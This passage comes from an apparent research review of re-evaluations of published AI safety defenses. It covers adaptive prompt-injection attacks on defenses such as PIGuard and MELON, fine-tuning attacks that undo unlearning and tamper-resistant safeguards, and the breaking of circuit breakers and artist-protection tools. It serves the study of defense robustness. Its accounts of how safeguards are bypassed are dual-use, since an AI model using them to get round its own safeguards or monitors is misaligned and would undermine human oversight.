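MetaSecAlign's paper had reported 2% attack success. The other four defenses did no better when re-attacked on the tests from their original papers. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's paper had reported that the defense missed almost no injections, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defense.

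The clearest example of the problem with fixed attacks is a model with no defense. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in all 80 scenarios, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of them. A useless defense added to GPT-5 Mini could therefore have received a perfect score on the standard test.

PIGuard did best, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, but with it the agent finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if it were tuned to a tolerable rate of false alarms. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker was unaware of the defense and 95% when the attacker had its paper and code.

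There are more exceptions on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success from 75% to 47% and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless write that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results much better than the Spotlighting result on GPT-5 Mini. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They may be right, since they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, but they didn't test this.

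### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also organized a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, writing text for the agent to come across during its work and watching what it did. The organizers didn't tell contestants which models they were attacking or whether a defense was running, but contestants still beat every challenge.

At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

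Even a defense that loses every challenge can stop most attempts, and one result in the contest data favors MELON. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. For other defenses, the success rate was often higher with the defense than without it. On the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Each comparison rests on one task, and the people who tried the two versions may have differed in skill, so neither is strong evidence alone.

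### Why the original tests were static

Tests of image defenses had become stricter partly because strong attacks took little compute. Gradient attacks work much less well on text, because text can only be changed by whole words or word fragments, and a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. One well-known automated attack on language models sends about 256,000 queries to tune one short string. Skilled human attackers do better but are expensive. Nasr and colleagues found that most teams testing defenses therefore reused a published list of attack prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a general-purpose attack on a small budget without adapting it to the defense.

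They conclude that in this respect the testing of language model defenses is "strictly worse" than the field's practice a decade ago. They support the claim with examples, not a count of how many papers use adaptive attacks. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the estimate by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive tests were still rare in 2017, although adaptive testing has declined since 2020. Data Sentinel's team did try adaptive attacks in its original tests, but they were weak.

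Other re-evaluations also got past published defenses, but less often. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already tested eight defenses against prompt injection earlier in 2025 and got past each of them more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable and the fixed ones on 420.

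Some researchers have responded by making narrower claims for their defenses. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only to attacks written without reference to the defended model. It also reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most configurations, but does not present this as robustness, because a failed attack run does not prove that a defense is robust. Several teams in the 2020 study had treated such failures as evidence of robustness.

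### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Nasr and colleagues do not say in their main text that they asked the defense teams to check the results, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020. However, two of the attackers had worked on the defenses. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the guide to prompt sandwiching.

One could argue that the other defenses are still useful even if they can be broken, because breaking them takes attackers time and money, and they discourage some attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave this question out. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they argue that a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way that cryptography is. They acknowledge that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

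Their own data give a rough estimate of how many extra queries a defense forces an attacker to make. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense and 46 with PIGuard, the most of any defense tested. The median leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so it understates the difficulty. An automated attacker can easily make 33 more queries. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5 Mini took 58 queries with no defense.

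Results for newer models strengthen the argument that robustness depends on the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on it as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

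Narisetty and colleagues take these figures to mean that the chance of failure climbs toward certainty. The figures actually climb more slowly than that. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after a hundred attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.047)^{100}\approx 99\%,$$

and Anthropic measured 63%. Some of the scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, and a hundred attempts weren't enough for those. So resistance of this kind has some value where an attacker gets few tries, or where someone notices the failed ones. It has much less where an attacker can practice on a copy of the same system.

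### Are these problems harder than the old ones?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML 2026 paper, that research on attacking and defending language models has problems that go deeper than weak tests. The full title includes the claim that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", but in the text they warn more cautiously that another decade of work may fail to produce any. Carlini and Tramèr co-authored both this paper and the twelve-defense study, so it is not independent support for that study.

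Rando and colleagues first claim that the problems are harder to define. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. Any text might cause a jailbreak, so there is no equivalent of the perturbation budget in image attacks. They list prompt injection as hard to define too, but also write that its goal is often clear and that success can be measured directly, for example by checking whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. Jailbreaks therefore fit this claim better than prompt injection does.

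They argue that the problems are also harder to solve. Without a bounded set of attacks, a defender cannot prove anything about robustness. Adversarial training also has no reliable way to generate worst-case attacks, so teams train against attacks they already know.

Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and such judges make mistakes and can be fooled. A defense that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge overlooks. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Companies also change their models without notice, so a later team may not be testing the same system. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* says that comparison with earlier adaptive attacks is also generally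 difficult because reproducible implementations are lacking.

Rando and colleagues set out four opposing views:

- **The field is finally working on the right problem.** Small changes to pixels were always a stand-in for real attacks, so the difficulty may just mean that researchers have stopped simplifying. Rando and colleagues don't really dispute this. They want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real weakness or to advance the science, and they think that the science needs narrower problems with exact definitions.
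- **Jailbreaks may be easier to stop.** A classifier has to recognize a cat in some pictures and not in others, but a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They answer that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including answers to a series of questions that each look innocent.
- **Lowering the chance of failure may be enough.** Companies now surround their models with several safeguards and keep the details private. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that it prevents outsiders from testing the system properly.
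- **Progress is already happening.** Newer models are harder to attack. They reply that the average case has improved while the worst case has barely moved.

The last of these views has the most evidence behind it. If Gemini 4 Argon really resists two thirds of adaptive attacks at the largest budget, that seems like progress, even though an attacker may need only one success. It is difficult to say how much of the improvement is real, because nobody has run the same strong attack on both the older and newer models.

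### When the guard reads the answer key

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an evaluation error that can inflate a defense's score even if the attack is good. Many systems put a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests, in front of the main model. A harmful request can then fail because the guardrail blocks it or because the main model refuses it, and papers usually report the two together and credit the guardrail with both.

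The two are easy to separate. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message without passing the request to the main model, so testers can count those messages. Zhang and colleagues did this for one text guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each condition.

| What the guardrail could read | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share |
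|---|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless line of text, with the request in a picture | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The three conditions would normally have the same description in a results table. An attacker can bring about either of the first two, but the third can't occur in a deployed system, because the plain request exists only in the test data. A guardrail that reads that request is scored using information it wouldn't have in deployment.

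The error also changes measured attack success. Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO, a defense that checks a model's answer and, if it seems harmful, writes a new one from a caption of the picture. When ECSO was also given the plain request, which an attacker would not send, attack success fell by as much as 63 percentage points. Without it, the fall was 3 points, which was not statistically significant. They had collected those two figures on different days, and when they repeated some of the comparisons in a single session, the inflation was smaller but still large, at 23 to 49 points. The plain request mattered mainly when ECSO wrote the new answer, though they had predicted that it would help ECSO recognize harm.

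Other defenses kept more of their measured effect after the correction. WildGuard still lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points, about a third to a sixth of the reduction measured under the flawed protocol. A defense that rewords each request several times and takes a majority vote lost none of its effect, because its protection doesn't depend on reading the plain request.

The error seems to come more from the test software than from careless researchers. ECSO's reference code stores only one version of each prompt and can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded, so a faithful copy of the code reproduces the error. Zhang and colleagues audited the benchmark and four other test programs and found that most allowed the same mistake, but the only result they could show it had inflated was their own. Their figures also break down refusals and do not measure harm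 prevented, so a system whose guardrail contributes nothing can still be safe if the model behind it refuses.

### Defenses that held in 2026

The best candidates for a lasting defense are rules in ordinary software outside the model, which no prompt can change. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's instructions and ran an adaptive attacker against nine setups, one of them undefended. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, some of them slowly. Prompt sandwiching had leaked only fragments after 25 rounds of ten attacks but leaked secrets at round 277, so a short test would have made it look effective. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

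That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter and the program that scores leaks both search replies for exact text. A reply that disguised or reworded a secret would get past both and count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent, which checks each action an agent attempts against a list of permissions. On AgentDojo, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent lowered the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They present this as one small data point from a weak model and a single attack template, and say a stronger automated attack remains to be tried.

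The 2.6% is also a familiar warning sign, because an attacker who knows the defense should never do worse than one who doesn't. The figure to cite for Progent is therefore at least 4.2%. The result still differs from those in the twelve-defense study, where adapting the attack raised its success from near zero to above 90%. Narisetty and colleagues point out that related systems, including the plan-then-execute design CaMeL, have mostly been tested with fixed attacks or by their own creators. CaMeL's creators reported no successful injections within their threat model, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without the defense.

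## Failed claims in unlearning, tamper resistance, internal-state safeguards and watermarking

Most of the defenses described so far face attackers who can change only the input. A company that publishes a model's parameters also faces attackers who can change the model. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), and a handful of training steps can be enough to stop it refusing harmful requests. Filters and monitoring don't help once the model runs on someone else's computer, so researchers have tried to build safeguards into the parameters themselves. Re-evaluations since 2024 have found exaggerated claims about these safeguards too, and some of the causes didn't arise with image classifiers.

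### Unlearning: knowledge removed or only hidden

Unlearning methods try to delete particular knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and leave everything else intact. If this works, it is safer than training a model to refuse, because no jailbreak can bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. A common test is WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. A model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

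Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and RMU in 2024. RMU is a method that adds noise to a model's internal signals when the model detects a forbidden topic. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RMU together with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and DPO, an ordinary safety-training method that teaches a model to refuse. They used the RMU checkpoint Li's team had released and trained the other two models themselves. All three started from the same model, which scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

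| Method | Accuracy with the safeguard | Best attack that left the parameters alone | After training on ten unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% |

The ten examples came from a set that excludes the tested knowledge by design, so they can't have taught the models the answers. Much of the knowledge must have been in the parameters all along. After 1,000 such examples, all three models were back at their original accuracy. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, which held up best in both tests, but it also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by six points.

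RMU had looked robust partly because its noise disrupts the usual automated attack, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. This disruption is close to gradient masking. Łucki and colleagues slightly changed what the search maximized, and it found text that raised accuracy to 53.9% without changing the model.

Li's team claimed only that RMU protects against attackers who do not have the model's parameters, and their original paper reported that fine-tuning undoes it. Most of these results therefore refute the idea that RMU removes knowledge, not the team's narrower claim. The narrower claim failed in a separate study, also led by Li. According to *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), handwritten jailbreaks got past RMU in that study.

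When an attacker retrains a model and it then answers correctly, the model may have recalled the answer or just learned it. Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell these apart, starting from an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if and only if

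$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the parameters after unlearning would look no different, apart from random variation.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimated it with sets of independent facts. They applied unlearning to a whole set, retrained the model on four fifths of it, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone date an unrelated one, so any recovery on the held-out facts must come from knowledge that the unlearning had only hidden. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

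They also ran the test on a model they had built to hide facts without losing them. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. Like the planted adversarial examples of Zimmermann and colleagues, this shows that the test can find what it is meant to find.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts, when they fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then applied unlearning. RMU again hid the facts, but the other two methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Since the original model can't have scored more than 100%, these two models scored below 35% on the birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so little of the information can have remained. Researchers sometimes evaluate unlearning on invented facts, and Deeb and Roger warn that this can overstate robustness, though they tried only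 one such dataset. Their test also can't prove removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

Later work mostly accepts these findings. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) repeats the conclusion that unlearning is about as robust as safety training, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes unlearning as vulnerable to retraining and jailbreaks. Benchmarks have been slower to change. *PrivUn* (2026) points out that three well-known benchmarks, including WMDP, cover only attackers who observe a model's outputs. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that multiple-choice questions often overstate how much a model has unlearned.

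*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the pretraining data instead, so that there is less dangerous knowledge to hide. Deeb and Roger had dismissed that option as impractical because the datasets are so large.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some teams have tried to make safeguards that fine-tuning can't remove. Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed RepNoise, which pushes a model's inner representations of harmful material toward random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe after them. They originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested TAR against 28 attacks.

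Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-ran the original tests on the released models with the original code, and checked their setup with both teams. The original code for RepNoise gave the attack its training examples in the same order every time, so repeating a run always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues changed only this, shuffling the examples and running each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range they found, but in two of the three groups of settings the most successful attack left the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard.

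The results for TAR were similar. Its released model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions before any attack. The original paper reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In five runs each, all three attacks raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the accuracy of the model without TAR.

A single attack run is a poor test of a safeguard because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If each run has an independent 30% chance of success, a team that tests its safeguard once has a 70% chance of seeing it hold, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of breaking it.

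The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the teams' own training programs with a widely used one. An ordinary change to the training schedule had the same effect against TAR. The first released TAR model failed even without an attack. It scored 25% when the testers gave it bare questions and compared the probabilities of the four letters, but above 45% when they used the model's normal chat format and read its whole answer. The TAR team's second model fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

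Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which damages the model before the attacker gets anything useful. Like gradient masking, this would stop the attacker's search without removing what the attacker is looking for. Other results support the comparison. Training TAR's model on the harmless data it was supposed to remember brought back much of the dangerous knowledge, and training on 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. Deeb and Roger had also recovered the hidden knowledge from a RepNoise model after trying many training settings.

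The TAR team's reporting hid a weakness that its own tests had found. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model and needs less computation, largely broke TAR. But only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main results gave the average over all of them. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would choose one of the two.

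Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. The current version of their paper says that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps, reports 26 attacks, and states that it considers only fine-tuning, not jailbreak prompts. Qi and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly test the revised claim. Qi and colleagues also recommend narrower claims, which they compare with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the safe isn't unbreakable.

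A narrow claim about a defense can still omit the attacks that attackers would try first. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the more effective attack raised the success rate against SEAM from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%, depending on the test. Against TAR, that attack succeeded 26% of the time on one test, compared with 85% without a safeguard.

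Kuo and colleagues' study shows that these safeguards cover less than a reader might assume, but it doesn't refute TAR's narrower claim. They trained both safeguards themselves and used the version of TAR that teaches refusal, which the original team had found only marginally effective. Their paper also reports both 33% and 77% for TAR on one test, for what it describes as the same search. They counted a harmful request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which favors the attacker, but a single variant chosen in advance still succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on one test and 84% on another. TAR still helped against fine-tuning, lowering the success rate from 76.6% to 50.4%.

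Researchers still publish comparisons based on one random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise at first beat a rival safeguard called BECON in two settings. The researchers then repeated those two comparisons with two more seeds, and BECON did better on both new seeds in each setting. In one setting, RepNoise's harmfulness scores across the three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5 (lower is better). The extra seeds helped, but the researchers used them only where RepNoise had won, so their other results in that part of the paper still rest on a single seed.

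### Circuit breakers

Some safeguards act on a model's internal state while it is running. The best known are circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. This method trains a model so that when it starts to produce something harmful, its internal representations shift away from their usual course, which stops it from continuing.

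As part of their evidence, Zou and colleagues gave a model with circuit breakers the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its internal representations with those of the same model without them. The representations diverged sharply during those opening words, from the tenth layer onward. The researchers concluded that the method had its intended effect, and suggested that developers could monitor for this divergence and stop the model when it appears.

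The measurement shows that circuit breakers switch on for the harmful text in the test. A security claim depends on the harmful requests that don't trigger them, and a test on examples that do can't reveal those requests. Łucki and colleagues exposed a similar weakness in RMU, which also depends on recognizing a topic, by modifying a search to find text that kept the model from recognizing it.

Łucki and colleagues still thought in 2024 that the approach behind circuit breakers was more promising than RMU's random noise. In 2025, new adaptive attacks in the twelve-defense study succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers on the test from its original paper. Tramèr took part in both studies. The attacks had a large budget, so the result leaves open whether circuit breakers stop less determined users, but it shows that the internal measurements are not evidence of worst-case robustness.

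Internal measurements can mislead about unlearning too. Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers to the WMDP questions directly from the inner layers of the RMU model and got only 31.8% right, confirming Li's team's report that such readings fail. But the other attacks on the same model showed that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger note more generally that this kind of reading can find information in a model's activations, the signals it computes for a particular input, but can't detect everything stored in its parameters.

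### Protecting pictures and marking them

An artist may alter a picture as a defense, to stop someone from training an image generator to imitate their style. Shan and colleagues (2023) built *Glaze* for this purpose. It adds small changes to a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a distorted version of the style. In user studies with 1,156 participants from the artist community, 92% of the surveyed artists found the changes small, and the artists judged that Glaze disrupted imitation. The team also tested several countermeasures that an imitator might use.

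In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues re-tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Qi and colleagues cite the paper as a recent case in which slight changes to an attack, or to its implementation, defeated a published defense.

Hönig and colleagues wanted to compare the tools at the same perturbation budget. They set Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to 8/255, the budget Mist's developers had used, but couldn't do this for Glaze. Glaze limits its changes by a measure of how similar two pictures look, which sets no maximum for any single pixel, and it can exceed even that limit. The software is also closed and offers only three strengths, and its developers declined to share a version with finer control. Hönig and colleagues used the highest strength and judged by eye that Glaze had altered the pictures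 no more than the other tools had. Glaze may therefore have been at a disadvantage in the comparison, but the test used Glaze's strongest setting available to artists.

A company can replace a broken classifier, but an artist can't recall a picture after others have downloaded it. The protection these tools add therefore has to withstand whatever an imitator tries later, including methods that did not exist when the artist published the picture. Testing it against the countermeasures available in 2023 can't show that it will.

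A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output so that a detector can later identify the output as machine-made. A claim that a watermark survives editing is hard to check for similar reasons. A limit on the change to each pixel doesn't describe editing well, since shifting a picture slightly to one side can greatly change many pixel values and leave the picture just as useful. Researchers therefore have to specify which edits the claim covers and how much quality the edited picture may lose. They also have to report a false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every picture would catch every watermark. The result from Hönig and colleagues is a good reason to distrust a watermark tested only against a fixed list of edits, but they tested protections for artists, not watermarks, so it doesn't show that any particular watermark fails.

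### Old mistakes and new ones

Several of these failures would be familiar to anyone who had followed the image classifiers.

| Mistake | With image classifiers | With these safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails for reasons unrelated to security | Thermometer encoding blocks the gradient | RMU's noise disrupts the search; TAR makes fine-tuning unstable |
| Too little allowance for randomness | Stochastic activation pruning, tested with one random draw | RepNoise, tested with one fixed order of examples |
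| Averages hide the best attack | Reporting accuracy separately for each attack | TAR's average over 28 attacks |
| Testers ignore how the defense works | Fixed sets of known attacks | Benchmarks that only observe outputs |

The lack of an agreed attack budget is largely new. Researchers can argue about whether 8/255 is the right limit on changes to a pixel, but they all know what it means. For fine-tuning, they count steps, examples or computing time, and there's no simple way to convert between these. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples to recover most of RMU's hidden knowledge, while Qi and colleagues ran attacks of 1,000 steps with up to 64 examples in each, or up to 64,000 examples counting repeats. Tamirisa and colleagues set an upper limit by assuming that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, because at that point the attacker could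 train a new model without safeguards. That limit still allows a very wide range of budgets.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. A low multiple-choice score made TAR's first model look safer than it was. The same kind of score can also exaggerate a break, because correct choices show that the knowledge survived unlearning but are much weaker evidence that an attacker could use it. Łucki and colleagues found some text that restored most of RMU's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the model's written answers were often wrong or unusable. The 2026 position paper on language model attacks describes a similar difficulty in judging whether a jailbreak caused harm.

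Because attackers can retrain the model, a re-evaluation also needs a control to separate recall from new learning. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and training on unrelated data both provide one. Good performance after retraining on the forbidden material itself is much weaker evidence about whether the safeguard had removed anything.

These cases don't give a failure rate. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both papers stated their threat models clearly and explained when the safeguards would fail, so these two were probably better documented than most. The re-evaluations also have overlapping authors. At least one of Carlini, Tramèr, Rando, Wei and Peter Henderson of Princeton co-wrote each of the Łucki, Qi and Hönig studies. Deeb and Roger worked separately and reached similar conclusions about RMU and RepNoise, so the evidence against those two safeguards is the strongest.

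## How often and how fast published defenses fail

Failure rates in the re-evaluations range from about a fifth to 100%, mostly because researchers chose defenses differently and used different definitions of failure. The studies provide some evidence about particular kinds of defense, but not a single failure rate for the field.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can break image defenses on their own in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, keeping only defenses that differed from one another and had code they could run. An agent succeeds if it cuts a model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

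| Study | Defenses examined | How the researchers chose them | Broken | Typical fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detection methods | First seven papers by date | 10 of 10, one only partly | No common accuracy measure |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 image defenses | All at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 7 of 9, one only partly | Median 40 points, for the five with a quoted accuracy claim |
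| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defenses | Accepted at a leading conference, one per idea | 13 of 13, some only partly | 13 to 52 points, where the figures are comparable |
| Croce and Hein | 49 models that always answer a picture the same way | Model or code available, mostly leading conferences | 13 of 49 lost over 10 points | Median 3.9 points |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 language model defenses | To cover a range of techniques | 12 of 12, ten at 90% attack success or more | Attack success from near zero to about 90% or more |
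| Carlini and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench* | 51 implementations | Varied defenses whose code ran | 11 of 51, by the best single agent | Average accuracy from 85.8% with no attack to 63.5% |

The agents broke few defenses partly because they failed to test many of them properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them on real research code, got 31 of the 51 defenses into a form it could attack and found a usable gradient for only 22. The 11 it broke are half of those 22, and some of the others may have survived only because their code was hard to work with. By July 2025, four months later, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the same defenses and several agents together broke 37%, according to the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

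The criterion also doesn't account for what each paper claimed. The paper on cascade adversarial training, for example, claimed only 16% accuracy, so the defense could count as broken even if that claim was correct. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating any single successful attack as a definitive break, since they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings.

### Why the rates do not combine

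Excluding the agents and Croce and Hein's fixed procedure, the four remaining studies examined 44 defenses and at least partly broke 42, or 95%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 85% to 99%. The interval describes only the mix of defenses that the four teams happened to select, and Carlini belonged to all four.

Adversarial training accounts for much of the difference between the studies. Let $s$ be the share of published defenses that are variants of it, $r_A$ the failure rate among those variants, and $r_O$ the failure rate among all other defenses. The overall rate is then

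$$r = s\,r_A+(1-s)\,r_O.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the variants and 85% of all other defenses fail. The overall failure rate is then 65% if a quarter of all defenses are variants, and 25% if three quarters are. Nobody seems to have measured this share, $s$, so we couldn't calculate the overall rate even if we knew both failure rates exactly.

The way researchers handle near-copies has the same effect. *AutoAdvExBench* includes only one or a few of the dozens of adversarial training variants that differ only in training details, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. Croce and Hein kept many such variants in their set. The two ICLR 2018 defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training, and counting them as one would raise that study's failure rate from 78% to 88%.

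### What nine and thirteen defenses can show

For the defenses that Athalye and colleagues set out to test, 7 of 9 is simply the result, with no sampling error, since they tested all of them. Uncertainty comes in when someone extends the figure to similar papers from other conferences. The Wilson interval is suitable for small samples like this one. It collects every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising:

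$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=7/9$, $n=9$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 45% to 94%. (The textbook formula, an average plus or minus two standard errors, would give an upper end of 105%.) Counting only the six full breaks gives an interval of 35% to 88%. So the ICLR study is consistent with anything from slightly fewer than half of such defenses failing to nearly all of them failing.

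Even this range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the nine results as independent and all seven failures shared one flaw.

If the thirteen defenses of 2020 had been picked at random, a true failure rate below about 79% would produce thirteen straight failures less than 5% of the time, since $0.79^{13}\approx 0.05$. The picks weren't random, though, and this bound wouldn't hold if the team were even modestly good at choosing breakable targets. If the field's failure rate were 60% but each defense the team picked had a 95% chance of failing, all thirteen would still fail about half the time.

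### Counting from the other end

Another approach is to measure what share of all defenses have been shown to fail. Carlini and colleagues write in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. They also had a list of 1,652 papers that a language model had flagged as possible defenses. Thirty out of 1,652 is under 2%.

The studies they cite for the thirty cover 34 defenses and leave out the ICLR 2018 study. Adding its seven brings the total to 41, or 2.5% of the flagged list. Even counting only known breaks, that percentage is somewhat too low, because many papers on the list are not defenses.

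The 2.5% is a floor because most of the papers have never had a published re-evaluation. A defense that nobody has attacked counts the same as one that has withstood ten expert attempts. The 2.5% and the 78% are consistent because the first is the share of defenses that someone has publicly shown to fail, while the second is the share that failed when someone examined a whole conference's defenses.

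People in the field usually have the higher figure in mind. In the abstract of his 2019 talk, Carlini wrote that researchers had proposed several hundred defenses and that most were "quickly broken." The main re-evaluations from 2016 to 2018 had broken 18. Nobody had broken close to half of the several hundred, so his "most" was an extrapolation, perhaps a good one, from the defenses that people had examined.

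The share of defenses that go unexamined is unlikely to shrink. Carlini's running list of papers on adversarial examples reached 13,697 entries, and a continuation hosted by Waseda University added 2,806 more between September 2025 and September 2026, about eight a day. Both lists mix attacks with defenses, and the continuation selects papers with a text classifier, so neither can be used as the denominator for a failure rate. Even so, the literature is far larger than a few dozen careful re-tests can cover.

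### Biases in both directions

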